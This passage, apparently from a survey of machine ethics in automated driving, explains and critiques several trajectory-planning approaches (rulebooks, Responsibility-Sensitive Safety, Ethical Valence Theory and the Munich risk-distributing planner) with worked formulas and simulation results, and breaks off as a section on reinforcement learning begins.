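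A strict ranking can lead to very bad choices when the scores are continuous. Suppose pedestrians rank above passengers. One path gives a pedestrian a one-in-a-million chance of being hit and the passenger a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying. Another doubles the pedestrian's chance to two in a million but leaves the passenger almost completely safe. A strictly lexicographic planner takes the first path, because it considers the passenger's risk only if the pedestrian's risk is exactly equal on both. Designers can avoid this by treating any risk below some level as zero, but then they have to choose the level.

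### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible system, developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule is a function that takes everything that happens on the road, including what other road users do, and returns a number for how badly the car broke the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. These scores allow a car that cannot avoid breaking a rule to break it as little as possible.

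A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When the rulebook ranks all its rules from top to bottom, this gives the lexicographic order. But a rulebook may leave two rules unranked relative to each other, and then it may not determine which of two outcomes is better.

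Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a parked vehicle that partly blocks the lane. They consider four trajectories and score each as breaking a rule (1) or keeping it (0):

| Trajectory | Gets stuck | Leaves the lane | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: drive up to the vehicle and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: cross the line and pass with enough room | 0 | 1 | 0 |
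| d: cross the line and take a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest, which eliminates path a. A rule that favours shorter paths ranks lowest, so c beats d. The car squeezes past on path b if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the vehicle, and crosses the line on path c if clearance ranks higher. The planning software for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, produced both paths when Censi and colleagues swapped the order of these two rules. If the rulebook leaves them unranked, engineers may choose either path.

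This freedom is deliberate, as it would let a government publish a short rulebook with the priorities it cares about and each manufacturer add the rest. Censi and colleagues define three ways of adding detail: ranking two rules that had no order, merging rules of equal rank into one, and adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these can reverse a preference set by the original rulebook. A manufacturer that merges two rules may still use a weighted sum of their scores, but those weights can never override a higher-ranked rule.

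By 2019 nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering every traffic rule in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. One rule, for example, would forbid scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and consider every other priority open to discussion. They argue that public debate, rather than engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

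In another of their tests, such a priority changes which vehicle the car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The one in the car's own lane is going the wrong way. The planner can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so the car would need nearly 13 metres to stop even if the other vehicles stood still. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down before it hits the vehicle there. When the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's own fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, but is not at fault.

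### A safe distance and a definition of blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is built around fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a guarantee that did not depend on test mileage. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

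RSS instead interprets the legal duty of care mathematically. Under its rules, a driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on a right of way that others have not given. Drivers must also be careful where they can't see well, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

The first of these rules requires a safe following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate it for a reasonable worst case. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a moderate rate until it stops. The minimum distance is

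d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it promises to apply afterwards, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. If the result is negative, the formula uses zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

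- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, plus 0.4 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s.
- It then needs 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres to stop.
- The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop.

The safe distance is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. This distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres is enough. If it has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it needs 68 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine which mistakes by other people a driver must be ready for.

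Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. RSS specifies how each must respond, usually by braking or by ending a sideways movement, and anyone who fails to do so is responsible for a resulting accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions happen if everyone responds properly. The car checks its position against each road user separately and applies the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

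Other researchers have since examined the model more formally. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, in which a car must avoid aggressive driving but may drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide. It also converts the model into code that engineers can test in a simulator, so they can use any failure to correct the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the subject, cites extensions for swerving and for uncertain perception, and a study that calibrated the model using records of everyday driving.

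### What avoiding blame leaves out

A car can be blameless and still hurt someone it could have protected. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may continue at normal speed, "without worrying about the pedestrian", and is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop. This is a fair way to assign blame to an adult, but a small child at the kerb is more likely to step out, and a careful human driver would slow down for one whether or not the law required it.

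RSS requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can, but it counts a manoeuvre as evasive only if it avoids the collision completely. If harder braking would reduce the speed of a crash from 50 to 20 km/h without preventing it, the duty to evade does not apply. The car must still brake at the minimum rate. A sensible engineer would make it brake harder, but for reasons outside the model.

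The model also does not rank safe options. For a car passing a cyclist as a lorry approaches, RSS sets a minimum gap on each side. If the road is wide enough for both gaps with half a metre left over, RSS has no rule for whether the cyclist or the lorry should get the extra room. Mobileye's design leaves such choices to a separate driving policy designed for comfort and progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to define a minimum standard that engineers could verify, so these omissions are not errors, but they become a problem if a manufacturer treats the standard as a complete ethics of driving.

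### Claims of different strength

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, a theory of what the car owes to each person, in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. Everyone on the road, including the passenger, has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much importance society attaches to protecting people like them. A moral profile then combines claims and valences into a decision.

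Evans and colleagues measure harm by multiplying the change in a person's speed during a collision by a number for how vulnerable that person is. They treat a collision as severe above a certain change in speed, which is 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for people in a car that crashes head-on. They describe two profiles:

- Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe.
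- Under threshold egoism, the car protects its own passengers, as long as the risk to someone with a higher valence is not severe.

They tested both profiles in a simulated crash dilemma. A self-driving car carrying one young person and two adults can swerve left into another occupied car, go straight on and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the people in the self-driving car have the lowest.

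At 15 m/s (54 km/h), every option is severe for somebody. The altruistic car therefore protects its passengers instead of the pedestrian. It hits the pedestrian because that gives its passengers the lowest expected harm (2.46, compared with 7.02 for hitting the other car and 12.64 for hitting the wall). The egoistic car hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, hitting either the pedestrian or the wall falls below the severe level, and the results reverse, with the altruistic car hitting the wall and the egoistic car hitting the pedestrian.

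The profiles' names are therefore a poor guide to what the car does. The reversal also shows a weakness of thresholds. Above a certain speed, the altruistic car switches from hitting the wall to hitting the pedestrian, and a small error in its estimate of the impact could make it switch too early or too late. The simulation avoided this problem by assuming the car knew everyone's position perfectly. The injury data for vehicles came from people aged 16 to 55 who were wearing seat belts, so the harm figures for the young passenger are rough at best.

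The valences are even more open to dispute. The example ranks young people first, old people second and other adults last, partly based on the Moral Machine, although people's answers about age depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Evans and colleagues do not defend this ranking, and they acknowledge that Germany's ethics code would probably rule it out and allow only distinctions between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. A ranking by physical vulnerability might satisfy the code, but it would count vulnerability twice because the harm measure already includes it.

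### One set of claims, several decision rules

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to ordinary driving and replaces the two profiles with a choice of decision rules. Its title reflects the view that machines cannot deliberate about ethics at all. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and always serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people would rightly call the result discrimination. They take machine ethics to mean designing limits that prevent such results, without pretending that the machine understands them.

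In ordinary driving, their planner already penalizes getting close to other road users. The new version multiplies that penalty by a weight for the strength of each person's claim. A car would therefore slow down earlier or leave more room for a cyclist than for a lorry if the cyclist's claim were stronger. This improves on the 2020 version, which used claims and valences only when a crash was unavoidable.

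When every action leads to a collision, the car uses one of three rules. Suppose one action would cause an expected harm of 6 to a cyclist and 1 to the passenger, while another would cause 4 to each.

The utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm. With equal weights, the totals for the two actions are 7 and 8, so the car takes the first. If the cyclist's harm counts double, the totals become 13 and 12, and the car takes the second.

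The contractarian rule, which draws on Rawls, minimises the largest harm to any one person, provided that everyone else's harm stays below a danger threshold. If 4 is below the threshold, the car takes the second action. The rule also forbids the car from breaking traffic law or endangering uninvolved people, for example by driving onto the pavement. The car may therefore not cross a solid line even to avoid a serious crash. Gerdes and Thornton would allow the car to cross, as would Censi and colleagues. In their 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues had said that avoiding harm to people should take precedence over traffic law.

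The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the harms are, then adds up the results. It favours the second action here because both people suffer equally. But if the measure compares people with each other, as the aim of the rule suggests, it is zero whenever everyone suffers the same harm. The rule then has the same fault as the equality principle, and could prefer two certain deaths to one bruise. Evans and colleagues suggest that other measures of inequality could be used, but the fault remains as long as the formula multiplies harm by a measure that falls to zero when harms are equal. Adding a separate penalty for inequality instead would avoid this.

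## Planners that distribute risk among road users

The research planner from the Technical University of Munich applies its ethical principles ten times a second throughout a journey, even when nobody is in danger, whereas Evans and colleagues apply their three decision rules only when every action leads to a collision. The planner's designers wanted the car to distribute small risks fairly as they arise, as an expert group of the European Commission had recommended. Geisslinger and colleagues published the planner in a journal in 2023. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger corrected one of the planner's formulas, tested the planner further and described its weaknesses.

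### Estimating who might get hurt

The planner generates candidate trajectories by pairing several sideways positions with several speeds that the car could reach in two seconds, then joining the car's present state to each pair with a smooth curve. For the car behind the cyclist, one candidate might end a metre to the left at 60 km/h and another directly behind her at her speed. Geisslinger settled on two seconds because longer horizons took more computing time without much improvement.

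The neural network forecasts where each road user will be from up to two seconds of that road user's past movement, the movement of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives an expected position with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner adds up the probability that falls inside the space the car would occupy at that moment and treats the sum as the probability of a collision.

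These probabilities are rough. The bell-shaped spread does not stop at kerbs or walls, so it assigns some probability to places the cyclist cannot reach and too little to the road. Geisslinger concludes that the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. The planner also does not account for the possibility that the sensors have misplaced the cyclist or missed her. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who used the same network in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, noticed that its forecasts were often physically impossible and understated the uncertainty in the first few moments. They substituted a simpler model whenever a forecast exceeded a limit on acceleration.

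The next step is to estimate how badly a collision would injure each party. The harm model starts with the sudden change in speed that party A would undergo in a collision with party B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 5 m/s. Her speed changes by 8.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. If the car instead hits a 15,000 kg lorry head-on, with both travelling at 14 m/s, the car's speed changes by 25.5 m/s and the lorry's by 2.5 m/s.

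A second formula turns the change in speed into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area come from the American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the team gave both sides the same c_area.

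H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse, so a crash almost certain to break someone's thigh can have nearly the same H as one almost certain to kill.

The planner calculates the risk to each person at each moment by multiplying the collision probability by the harm. It keeps only the highest value over the two seconds, because the risks of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent and cannot be added together. This gives each candidate trajectory one risk figure for each road user.

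### A limit on acceptable risk

The planner sorts candidate trajectories into four levels before it compares their costs. The lowest level contains physically impossible trajectories, the second contains those with a collision in the planned path, and the third contains those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The highest level contains the rest, which are valid. The planner selects from the highest level that contains any trajectories. If none is valid, it compares them by risk alone.

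Geisslinger demonstrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries approaching in the other lane. The cost function allows the car to take more risk in overtaking as its speed falls further below its target. The car overtakes if there is no limit, but with R_max set at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory exceeds the limit and the car stays behind the scooter. The planner has no specific rule about scooters or passing distances. The method depends on how far ahead the car plans. With a horizon of one second, it may pull out before it can assess the risk of the manoeuvre.

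The value of 10⁻⁷ is only an example, and it is less cautious than it looks. H is the probability that a collision causes a serious injury, so multiplying it by the probability of a collision gives the probability of a serious injury in each two-second period. A car that stayed exactly at the limit for an hour, or 1,800 such periods, would have about a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, which is roughly one every 5,600 hours. Real driving would stay far below the limit most of the time, but a regulator setting R_max would need to consider how often cars approach it.

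*Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, makes a first attempt to derive an acceptable level of risk by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport. It also considers psychological effects on whether people accept the cars. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest starting from the safety of human drivers, though they expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

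### Four principles in one formula

The planner distributes risk through the risk part of its cost function, which combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. With n road users, whose risks are R₁ to R_n, the costs are:

- Bayes: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n. This is the average risk.
- Equality: J_E = (sum of |R_i − R_j| over every pair of road users) / (number of pairs). This is the average difference between two people's risks.
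- Maximin: J_M = (largest harm to anyone)^γ.
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + r_nR_n. Each r is a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger.

The first two costs are averages, so that they do not grow just because a junction is busy.

The exponent γ reduces the maximin cost, which uses harm alone and would otherwise far outweigh the other costs. Harms are much larger than risks. For example, a harm of 0.4 with a 1% chance is a risk of only 0.004. Raising a harm between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. According to Geisslinger, the team set γ by experiment so that the average maximin cost was in a similar range to the others.

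### The cyclist and the lorry in numbers

Suppose the car is about to pass the cyclist as the lorry approaches, and the planner is comparing two valid trajectories. If the car passes close to her, her risk is 0.004, the car occupants' risk is 0.0002, and the lorry driver's is 0. The worst harm is 0.4. If the car passes wide, the cyclist's risk falls to 0.001, but the car's occupants and the lorry driver each face a risk of 0.002, and the worst harm is 0.5. These figures are made up and far higher than in normal driving. Each group of occupants counts as one road user, the weights on the first three principles are all 1, and nobody is responsible for the danger.

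| Cost | Pass close | Pass wide | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | Close |
| Equality | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | Wide |
| Maximin, γ = 1 | 0.4000 | 0.5000 | Close |
| **Total, γ = 1** | 0.4041 | 0.5023 | Close |
| Maximin, γ = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | Close |
| **Total, γ = 10** | 0.0042 | 0.0033 | Wide |

When the exponent γ is 1, the maximin cost makes up about 99% of the total, and the car passes close to the cyclist. When γ is 10, the maximin cost is small enough that the equality principle determines the choice, and the car gives the cyclist more room. The switch happens when γ reaches about 9. The weights and everyone's positions on the road are the same in both cases, so a regulator who inspected only the weights would miss the setting that determines how close the car comes to the cyclist.

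The harm model matters just as much. In this example, the lorry driver's risk is higher than the Munich formula would give someone in such a heavy vehicle. If it were 0.0005 instead of 0.002, the total risk would be 0.0035 for passing wide and 0.0042 for passing close, so the Bayes principle would favour passing wide too.

The car's total risk tends to look high next to the cyclist's or the lorry's, because the car can collide with both of them, while the planner considers only one possible collision for each of them, the one with the car. If the equality principle compared these totals, it would protect the car's occupants too much. Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the risks from individual collisions, so the car's risk from the cyclist and its risk from the lorry are separate entries. In this example, the equality principle would still favour passing wide if nearly all the car's risk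 came from the cyclist on the close path and from the lorry on the wide one.

### How the formula can reward danger

The responsibility cost has a minus sign because the planner is meant to give less weight to risks to people who created the danger. The team considers three grounds for responsibility. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach both physically and legally, and anyone who could collide with the car only by leaving that area counts as responsible. The second is bringing a heavy motor vehicle into traffic, for which a driver is assigned a small value of r however well they drive. The third is having had the chance to avoid the collision, which is usually true of a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead.

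The minus sign is dangerous if r is large. In the preprint, Geisslinger and colleagues divide the Bayes cost by the number of road users but do not divide the responsibility cost. Together, the two terms then count person i's risk as

w_B × (1/n − r_i) × R_i

With three road users and an r of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6, so these two terms would give a trajectory a better score for putting the responsible person in more danger. With ten road users, any r above 0.1 has this effect. The preprint's main formula also has a misprint, repeating J_B where J_R belongs, which cancels the Bayes principle. Another version, which Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022, has the right term but also leaves the responsibility cost undivided.

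Geisslinger warns in his dissertation that a car with such a formula could deliberately try to increase a responsible person's risk, which would amount to punishment. He therefore divides the responsibility cost by n as well. The combined term becomes w_B × (1 − r_i) × R_i / n, which cannot be negative because r_i is always below 1.

This solves the problem between the Bayes and responsibility costs, but the equality cost can cause it again. On the path close to the cyclist, the lorry driver faces no risk. Suppose a second path exposes the lorry driver to a risk of 0.0001 and is otherwise identical. The average risk rises by about 0.00003, but the average difference between people's risks falls by about 0.00007, because the lorry driver's risk is now closer to everyone else's. With equal weights, the planner would choose the second path over the first, although it is worse for the lorry driver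 and better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

In general, extra risk to the safest person raises the Bayes cost by 1/n of the increase and lowers the equality cost by 2/n of it. The weighted sum of the two therefore falls whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight. The team's first simulations used equal weights, which put the equality weight well above that level. A car will seldom have two paths that differ only in this way, so the effect on the road is probably small, but designers could rule it out by keeping the equality weight below half the Bayes weight. The limit would be lower still if the safest person could also count as responsible.

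Estimating r is also a problem because the planner has only the car's sensor data. If another vehicle swerves out of its lane to avoid something the sensors don't detect, the planner may assign responsibility to the other driver for a sensible reaction. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for his life. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility in Multi-Agent Spatial Interactions* (2023) objects more broadly that the simplified responsibility terms in trajectory planners are not based on definitions of responsibility from ethics and philosophy. It proposes a measure of causal responsibility for road users and others who move around one another. Such a measure would still not establish who deserves blame, which the Munich formula needs in order to discount someone's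 safety.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some scenarios are recordings of real traffic in countries such as Germany, the United States and China, and researchers wrote others to be especially dangerous. The ethical version gave all the principles equal weight, the selfish version minimised only the risk to the car itself, and the standard version did not count risk when scoring possible paths.

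Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group. Risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one. Injuries in the simulated crashes gave weaker support for the ethical planner, because total harm to people outside the car was about the same under both. The team attributes the mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

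Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from a survey and with each principle alone. The table gives the total harm from all crashes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The column for everyone outside the car includes vulnerable road users.

| Planner | People in the car | Everyone outside | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
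| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The largest improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one, and less than half as much to vulnerable road users, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit.

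Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2%, but it shifted harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles, as its designers intended. Harm to vulnerable road users fell from 3.41 to 1.50, while harm to the people in the car rose by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles, calculated by subtracting the vulnerable group from everyone outside the car, rose from 3.16 to 4.23. The amounts are small enough for a handful of collisions to account for them.

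The figures give less support to combining the principles. The Bayes principle alone did slightly better than the combination for every group except vulnerable road users, for whom the combination was better by only 0.08. Maximin alone was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk. The main argument for the combination is still that each principle alone gives an unacceptable answer in some imaginable case.

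Geisslinger also added the limit on acceptable risk to the ethical planner. Total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 14.13 with an R_max of 10⁻³, 13.32 with 10⁻⁴ and 12.00 with 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 with 10⁻⁶. A stricter limit may not make the car safer in these simulations, because the other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the car does. If the limit makes the car slow down, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

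The team also could not test the responsibility principle, which is the most disputed of the four and the only one that discounts a particular person's safety. Because the traffic was fixed, other drivers never tried to avoid a crash, so all the responsibility for avoiding one fell on the car.

The scenarios also do not represent normal traffic. They are so difficult that the winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 competition solved only 36% and 50% of the problems. A planner that shares risk well in near-crashes may behave differently in the thousands of uneventful overtakings between them, which the debate about cyclists mainly concerns.

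The planner was also still too slow for a car. It has to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but on one core of a laptop processor, forecasting the movements of five road users took about 85 milliseconds and calculating the legally reachable areas took another 22. The ethical formulas took almost no time, and most of the extra computation went into estimating collision probabilities and harm. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel processing to solve the problem. The university's press office announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023), and the dissertation still listed this as future work.

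The team published its code as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, with instructions for rerunning all three versions, so other researchers can check the simulation results. One run through all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor.

### Asking people for the weights

In their 2023 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and wrote that the real values should come from a social consensus among all road users. They left open whether countries, or even individuals, might have their own settings.

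In his dissertation, Geisslinger tried to measure what people want with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. None of its nine questions mentioned cars, and each gave two options for distributing risk between two strangers. In one example, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the Bayes principle is neutral. The worst harm is lower in A, but the risks are more equal in B. Anyone who chooses A therefore gives more weight to maximin than to equality, and nine such answers narrow down the weights a person gives to the three principles.

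Geisslinger excluded participants who answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of 273. On average, the remaining participants gave 53.5% of the weight to Bayes, 34.7% to maximin and 11.7% to equality. For 80.6% of participants, at least one set of weights fitted all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit only about 7% of the time. The three principles therefore describe these participants' choices well, but this may not hold for other people, since 80% of participants were men and most were in their twenties and German.

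The averages also don't show how widely respondents disagreed, especially about maximin. Geisslinger notes that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that a later survey ask people whether they could accept a given setting, since someone who prefers one setting may be willing to accept another.

The survey weights are also hard to transfer to the car because the survey and the planner calculate the maximin cost differently. The survey questions use the harm itself, which is the same as setting γ to 1, while the planner raises the harm to the power γ to make it comparable with risks. A weight of 34.7% has a very different effect on a harm of 0.4 than on 0.4 to the power of ten, so the survey does not measure how much people want maximin to count in the planner's formula.

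With equal weights and an exponent of 10, the car passed wide of the cyclist. With the survey weights and the same exponent, it passes close, because participants gave little weight to equality, the only principle that favoured passing wide. An exponent of 12 would make it pass wide again. Geisslinger describes the survey as a method for linking public opinion to an algorithm, and does not claim that it determines what the weights should be. To make that link, the survey would have to use the same exponent as the planner.

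### Whether the principles belong together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, a few months after its publication. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles may conflict in some scenarios. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of an older dispute in medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress recommend that doctors weigh several principles in each case. Bernard Gert and his co-authors reply that principles taken from rival theories give no guidance when they conflict, because no underlying theory explains which should prevail.

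The Munich team does not seem to have published a direct reply, but it would almost certainly agree that the principles conflict, since its argument for combining them depends on such conflicts. Geisslinger measured how often they conflict in simulated driving and found that they usually led to similar paths. In some scenarios, however, the paths chosen under two of the principles were on average more than ten metres apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting these scenarios to test other companies' cars, because the ethical choice makes the most difference there.

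The main disagreement is over whether adding the principles together justifies a decision or only produces one. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but it gives no reason for equality to count for 12% rather than 30%. Gert's objection would also apply to weights taken from a survey, since an average of people's preferences is not a reason. The team could fairly respond that the car has to act within a tenth of a second, and that no rival theory has produced a single principle that never leads to terrible results. That response justifies combining principles in some way, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights.

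The objection about context is strongest against the maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to Rawls. Someone can accept Rawls's theory of a just society and still see no reason to apply it to a lane change. The simulation results also count against the principle, since the planner that followed only maximin caused almost twice as much harm as the one that followed only the Bayes principle.

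### Risk as each road user sees it

The Munich planner calculates everyone's risk from the car's forecasts, without considering whether a cyclist knows the car is there. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues (2026) built and tested a planner that also estimates the risk from the cyclist's point of view.

They argue that a collision may injure one road user more than the other, that one may be less certain about what the other will do, and that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. The criticism is unfair about injury, because the Munich harm model calculates each party's change in speed and treats unprotected road users, such as cyclists, separately. But the planner does leave out how uncertain a cyclist is about what the car will do.

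Their planner therefore calculates two risks for every other road user. One uses the car's uncertainty about where that person will go. The other uses that person's uncertainty about where the car will go, which the car has to estimate. From these, Tolksdorf and colleagues define three costs:

- The egoistic cost is the average risk across all other road users as the car sees it.
- The altruistic cost is the average risk as those road users see it.
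- The collective cost is the mean of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The planner adds one of these to a penalty for straying from the intended route and speed, and minimises the total over the next few moments.

In one example, the car has to turn left at a T-junction as another vehicle approaches. It turns first with the egoistic cost, but stops and lets the other vehicle through with the altruistic or collective cost. Another example uses only the collective cost and varies how predictable the car is to other drivers. The car accelerates into a narrow gap between two of them when they are fairly sure what it will do, but slows down and takes a larger gap behind them when they are less sure.

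Tolksdorf and colleagues then simulated 683 scenarios from CommonRoad. Of these, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging, and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, under low, moderate and high uncertainty.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger and often made other people little safer than the collective planner did. Tolksdorf and colleagues compare the collective planner to human drivers, who also accept some extra risk to benefit others.

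These percentages are hard to apply to real traffic. Nobody yet has a good model of how uncertain other drivers are about a self-driving car, so the researchers assigned the three levels by hand and gave every other vehicle in a scenario the same one. They also made the injury estimate differ less between the two perspectives, because their model behaved oddly when they switched the speeds. The percentages therefore depend mainly on the uncertainty levels they chose.

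As in the Munich simulations, the other vehicles did not react to the car. This matters even more here, because one reason to care whether drivers are surprised is that surprised drivers brake or swerve, and in these simulations a driver whom the car cuts off does neither. The results also measure the planner's own risk estimates, not crashes. A planner built to minimise collective risk predictably scores well on collective risk, though the small disadvantage to the car was not guaranteed.

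A planner that considers other people's uncertainty can also disadvantage those who pay attention. In the merging scenarios, the altruistic planner kept an average of 9.6 metres from the nearest vehicle when it assumed high uncertainty, but 7.8 metres when it assumed low uncertainty. A cyclist who looks over her shoulder and sees the car coming might likewise get less room than one who does not. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this assertiveness as a benefit, because the car makes better progress when others can predict it. But seeing the car does not make the cyclist less fragile, and a car that passes closer because she looked takes away some of the safety she gained by looking.

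## Planners that learn ethical behaviour from data

Every planner described so far compares paths using rules or formulas that people wrote. A planner can also learn from practice, or from people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. Its designers then need fewer rules for particular situations, but they still have to decide what counts as a good result, and checking what the planner has learned is harder.

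### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly receives a description of its situation, takes an action and gets a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect as much total reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a limit. The training software usually multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

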